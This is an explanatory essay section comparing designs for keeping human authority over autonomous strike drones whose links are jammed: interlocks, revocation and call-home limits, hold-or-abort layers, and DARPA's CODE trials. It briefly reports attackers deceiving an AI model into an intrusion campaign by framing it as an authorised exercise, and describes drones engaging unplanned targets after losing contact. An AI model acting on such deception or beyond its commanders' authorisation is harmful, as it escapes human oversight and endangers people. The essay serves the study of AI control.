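The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* makes a related proposal. Commanders would divide the battlefield into areas by risk, each for a limited time, and decide how freely a machine may act based on the area and the machine's certified abilities. The same drone could then hunt for targets alone over an empty valley but need consent near a village. The time limit matters because people may enter the valley later.

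### Requests that nobody can answer

The interlock can allow an action, deny it, forward it to the command system for a decision, or escalate it to the responsible person. Without a link to command, it can only allow or deny. The paper lists the behaviour of a cut-off interlock among the matters that still need a formal specification.

Escalation can fail even when the link works, because tired reviewers start approving requests by reflex. Blycha and colleagues propose several protections. The agent cannot suppress or reroute a request, the interlock carries out only the exact act the person approved, and a record ties each approval to a name. If too many requests arrive, the interlock narrows the agent's scope or requires a second approver. Narrowing the scope gives an enemy with enough decoys another way to take away a drone's permissions, and requiring a second approver doubles the work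 just when reviewers are overloaded.

A commander can also reserve some kinds of attack for multi-party approval. In one arrangement, the commander and a legal officer each hold part of a digital key, and the attack cannot go ahead until both have approved. A drone that is out of contact cannot collect the parts, so it holds fire. The planner therefore decides which kinds of attack fall under single-platform approval during a jam and which become impossible.

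National caveats work similarly. Allied nations would record their caveats in a shared contract, and each nation's interlock would apply the same version. On a jammed drone, the interlock would still apply a standing ban on attacking power stations if someone had loaded the ban before launch, but not a ban that a government added an hour after launch.

No one knows how well any of this works in practice. A simulation of the architecture is under way at a supercomputing centre, but Blycha and colleagues have not reported results yet. They say their claims that the design prevents particular failures still need formal proof, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

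### Cancelling an order the drone cannot hear

Suppose the drone over the road loses its link at minute 10. At minute 12, allied troops turn onto the road and headquarters revokes the mission. In the architecture, the next message to the drone carries the revocation and triggers a hardware stop when it arrives. If the jamming lasts, the message does not arrive, and the drone keeps its authority until minute 45.

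The revocation can reach other systems before it reaches the drone. An allied system that has received it would refuse to deal with the drone and give it no targeting data, but the drone could still attack something its own camera has found. The system also records when headquarters cancelled the authority and when the drone stopped, which would help an inquiry but would not shorten the 33 minutes.

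As with the split network of command posts, only a time limit can end the drone's authority when no message can reach it. The architecture sets this limit with a *call-home clause*, which applies when an agent has gone too long without contact. With a ten-minute clause, the drone's authority to attack would lapse at minute 20, eight minutes after headquarters changed its mind. But if the drone normally has a few minutes of contact every half-hour, as in the opening example, the same clause would bar it from attacking for more than half of each gap, which would help an enemy even without jamming.

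The clause could cover only some permissions. Permission to attack could lapse after ten minutes while permission to watch the road lasted the full 45, so the drone would have something useful to report when the link returned.

### Act, hand over, hold or abort

In June 2026 the researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a third design in an opinion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. Oktenli argues that a human "on the loop" has no real authority over an action that finishes before the human can intervene. Oktenli's remedy is a layer outside the AI model that checks permission at the moment of action. One reason to put the check outside the model is a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers deceived a model by presenting break-ins at about thirty organisations as an authorised exercise. An enemy who uses this kind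 of deception to make a model act should still have to get past the separate check.

The layer has four possible outcomes. It lets the system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, such as collecting more sensor data. It refers the decision on a dangerous strike to a human. It holds the strike for a limited time while waiting for an answer, and aborts if no permission arrives. For the drone over the road, the layer might let the drone move its camera at once, but hold a strike for four minutes and abort it if headquarters does not reply.

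If a weapon must hand the strike to a human but its link is down, every such strike ends in an abort, and jamming would protect every launcher on the road. Oktenli answers this objection in a second article for the Modern War Institute, published in August, arguing that a weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the missing evidence. It could still navigate, keep track of a target, relay data or fly to a set area. It could even attack some classes of target if several independent sensors on board agreed. With this exception, holding is no longer an absolute default, and attacks on certain targets are pre-delegated.

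The August article also covers when a weapon should get a lost permission back. Oktenli's rule is to remove permission at once and restore it slowly, after the evidence has stayed good for some time or an operator has given new input. Otherwise, an enemy could choose when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off.

Slow recovery also makes it easier for an enemy to keep a drone from attacking. Suppose a drone needs 60 seconds of clean signal before it may attack again. An enemy who jams for one second in every minute could block its attacks indefinitely, with the jammer on less than 2% of the time. If permission returned at once, the same jamming would block attacks for only one second a minute. Oktenli wants testers to try pulsed jamming against the recovery rule, and wants the rule to vary with the weapon and the mission. Both would help a force find out how much of its ability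 to attack it is giving up in exchange for safety.

Oktenli also warns that checking each action separately can miss harm that builds up over a sequence. The four outcomes do little about this on their own. Sahoo's running total handles it better because it includes what the agent has already done.

### Drones that carried on

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme (CODE) took the opposite approach to aborting by default. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), it aimed for groups of drones to find and engage targets under established rules of engagement while one human mission commander supervised them.

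DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports a three-week test of CODE at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real drones and 24 virtual ones. The drones received their objectives from the mission commander. When they lost contact and satellite navigation, they kept working towards those objectives, sharing out tasks and engaging both planned targets and new ones that appeared during the flight, while facing simulated air defences.

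In a final demonstration in February 2019, six real Tigershark drones flew four runs with up to 14 virtual aircraft. According to DARPA (2019), a drone that lost contact used to revert to its last programmed mission, whereas drones with CODE could respond together to targets that nobody had planned for.

The mission commander had in effect delegated the choice of new targets in advance by setting the objectives. The two announcements do not state who wrote the rules for engaging targets that appeared later, or how often the drones chose wrongly. The Tigersharks stood in for strike aircraft and had about a tenth of their speed and performance. The trials therefore show that drones that had lost contact could keep cooperating, but provide little evidence on whether a commander should let them attack.

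The table compares how each design treats a new target that appears after the link has failed.

| Design | What the drone may do | Who decided in advance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo | Attack within its budget until it misses a check-in, then take only reversible actions | The commander, through the budget and check-in interval | An invented scenario with no lost link |
| Blycha and colleagues | Attack if the target fits the plan's area, time and class | The officer who approved the plan | A fictional exercise; simulation results to come |
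| Oktenli | Hold, then abort, unless the target is in a class that on-board sensors may confirm | Commanders and reviewers, before the weapon enters service | Argument only |
| CODE | Work with other drones to engage it | The mission commander, through the objectives | Test flights with simulated threats |

Later programmes have mostly aimed for less than CODE did. According to DARPA (2024), its Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy programme adds hardware and software to commercial drones so that they continue a predefined mission when the operator's link fails. This is close to what military drones did before CODE. The isolated drone has no new choices to make, but its mission can be out of date by the time it finishes.

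Two recent tests kept people more closely involved. In September 2026, US Navy staff wrote a mission plan and sent it to an MQ-20 drone, which carried it out (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). An F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A drone in flight in a test reported a month later (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). Neither report describes what the drone would do if its link failed.

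### When holding fire is dangerous

Sahoo and Oktenli both treat inaction as the safe choice when control weakens, which is a poor default for a platform under attack. A missile six kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds, so holding for four minutes would mean choosing not to defend the platform.

Sahoo's levels fit this case badly. At the Restricted level, the agent may take only reversible actions, which rules out shooting down an incoming missile. The stricter Minimal level mentions self-preservation, but it also suspends offensive actions and requires explicit permission for each action, which a jammed agent cannot get. The budget counts only harm the agent causes, so if the agent holds fire and the missile kills a truck's crew, its irreversibility total does not change.

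The mission-plan approach can work if the planner writes a rule for self-defence, but an expiry limit could still remove the permission during an attack. A drone guarding a convoy might need authority to defend it until the convoy arrives, however late, and a much shorter limit on pursuing attackers. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defence facing a mass attack needs different recovery rules from a weapon hunting near civilians, but leaves the force to set those rules.

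A lost link can also be evidence that an attack has begun. Suppose 2,000 fast objects approach convoys over some months, and 100 of them are hostile. The enemy jams the link during 90 of the 100 attacks, and the link fails by chance during 190 of the 1,900 friendly approaches. When the link is down, 90 of the 280 approaching objects are hostile, or 32%, compared with 5% overall. Assuming every shot hits, firing on all 280 is worthwhile when a hostile object that gets through does more than about 2.1 times the harm of shooting down a friendly one. If the drone ignored the state of the link, that threshold would be 19 times.

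An enemy can exploit that reasoning by jamming the convoy when only friendly aircraft are near, so that the convoy's guards fire on them. A self-defence rule therefore needs to require more than lost contact. It could require the object to be heading for the convoy, seconds from impact, and on no route that commanders have set aside for friendly aircraft. The Tornado over Kuwait would have appeared to the Patriot crew to meet the first condition, which is why the reserved route matters.

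Commanders can also choose which platforms to put in this position. A drone operating alone can hold fire under attack with only the drone at risk. If it is guarding people, holding fire also puts their lives at risk, and the commander must decide before launch how much certainty to require before it shoots.
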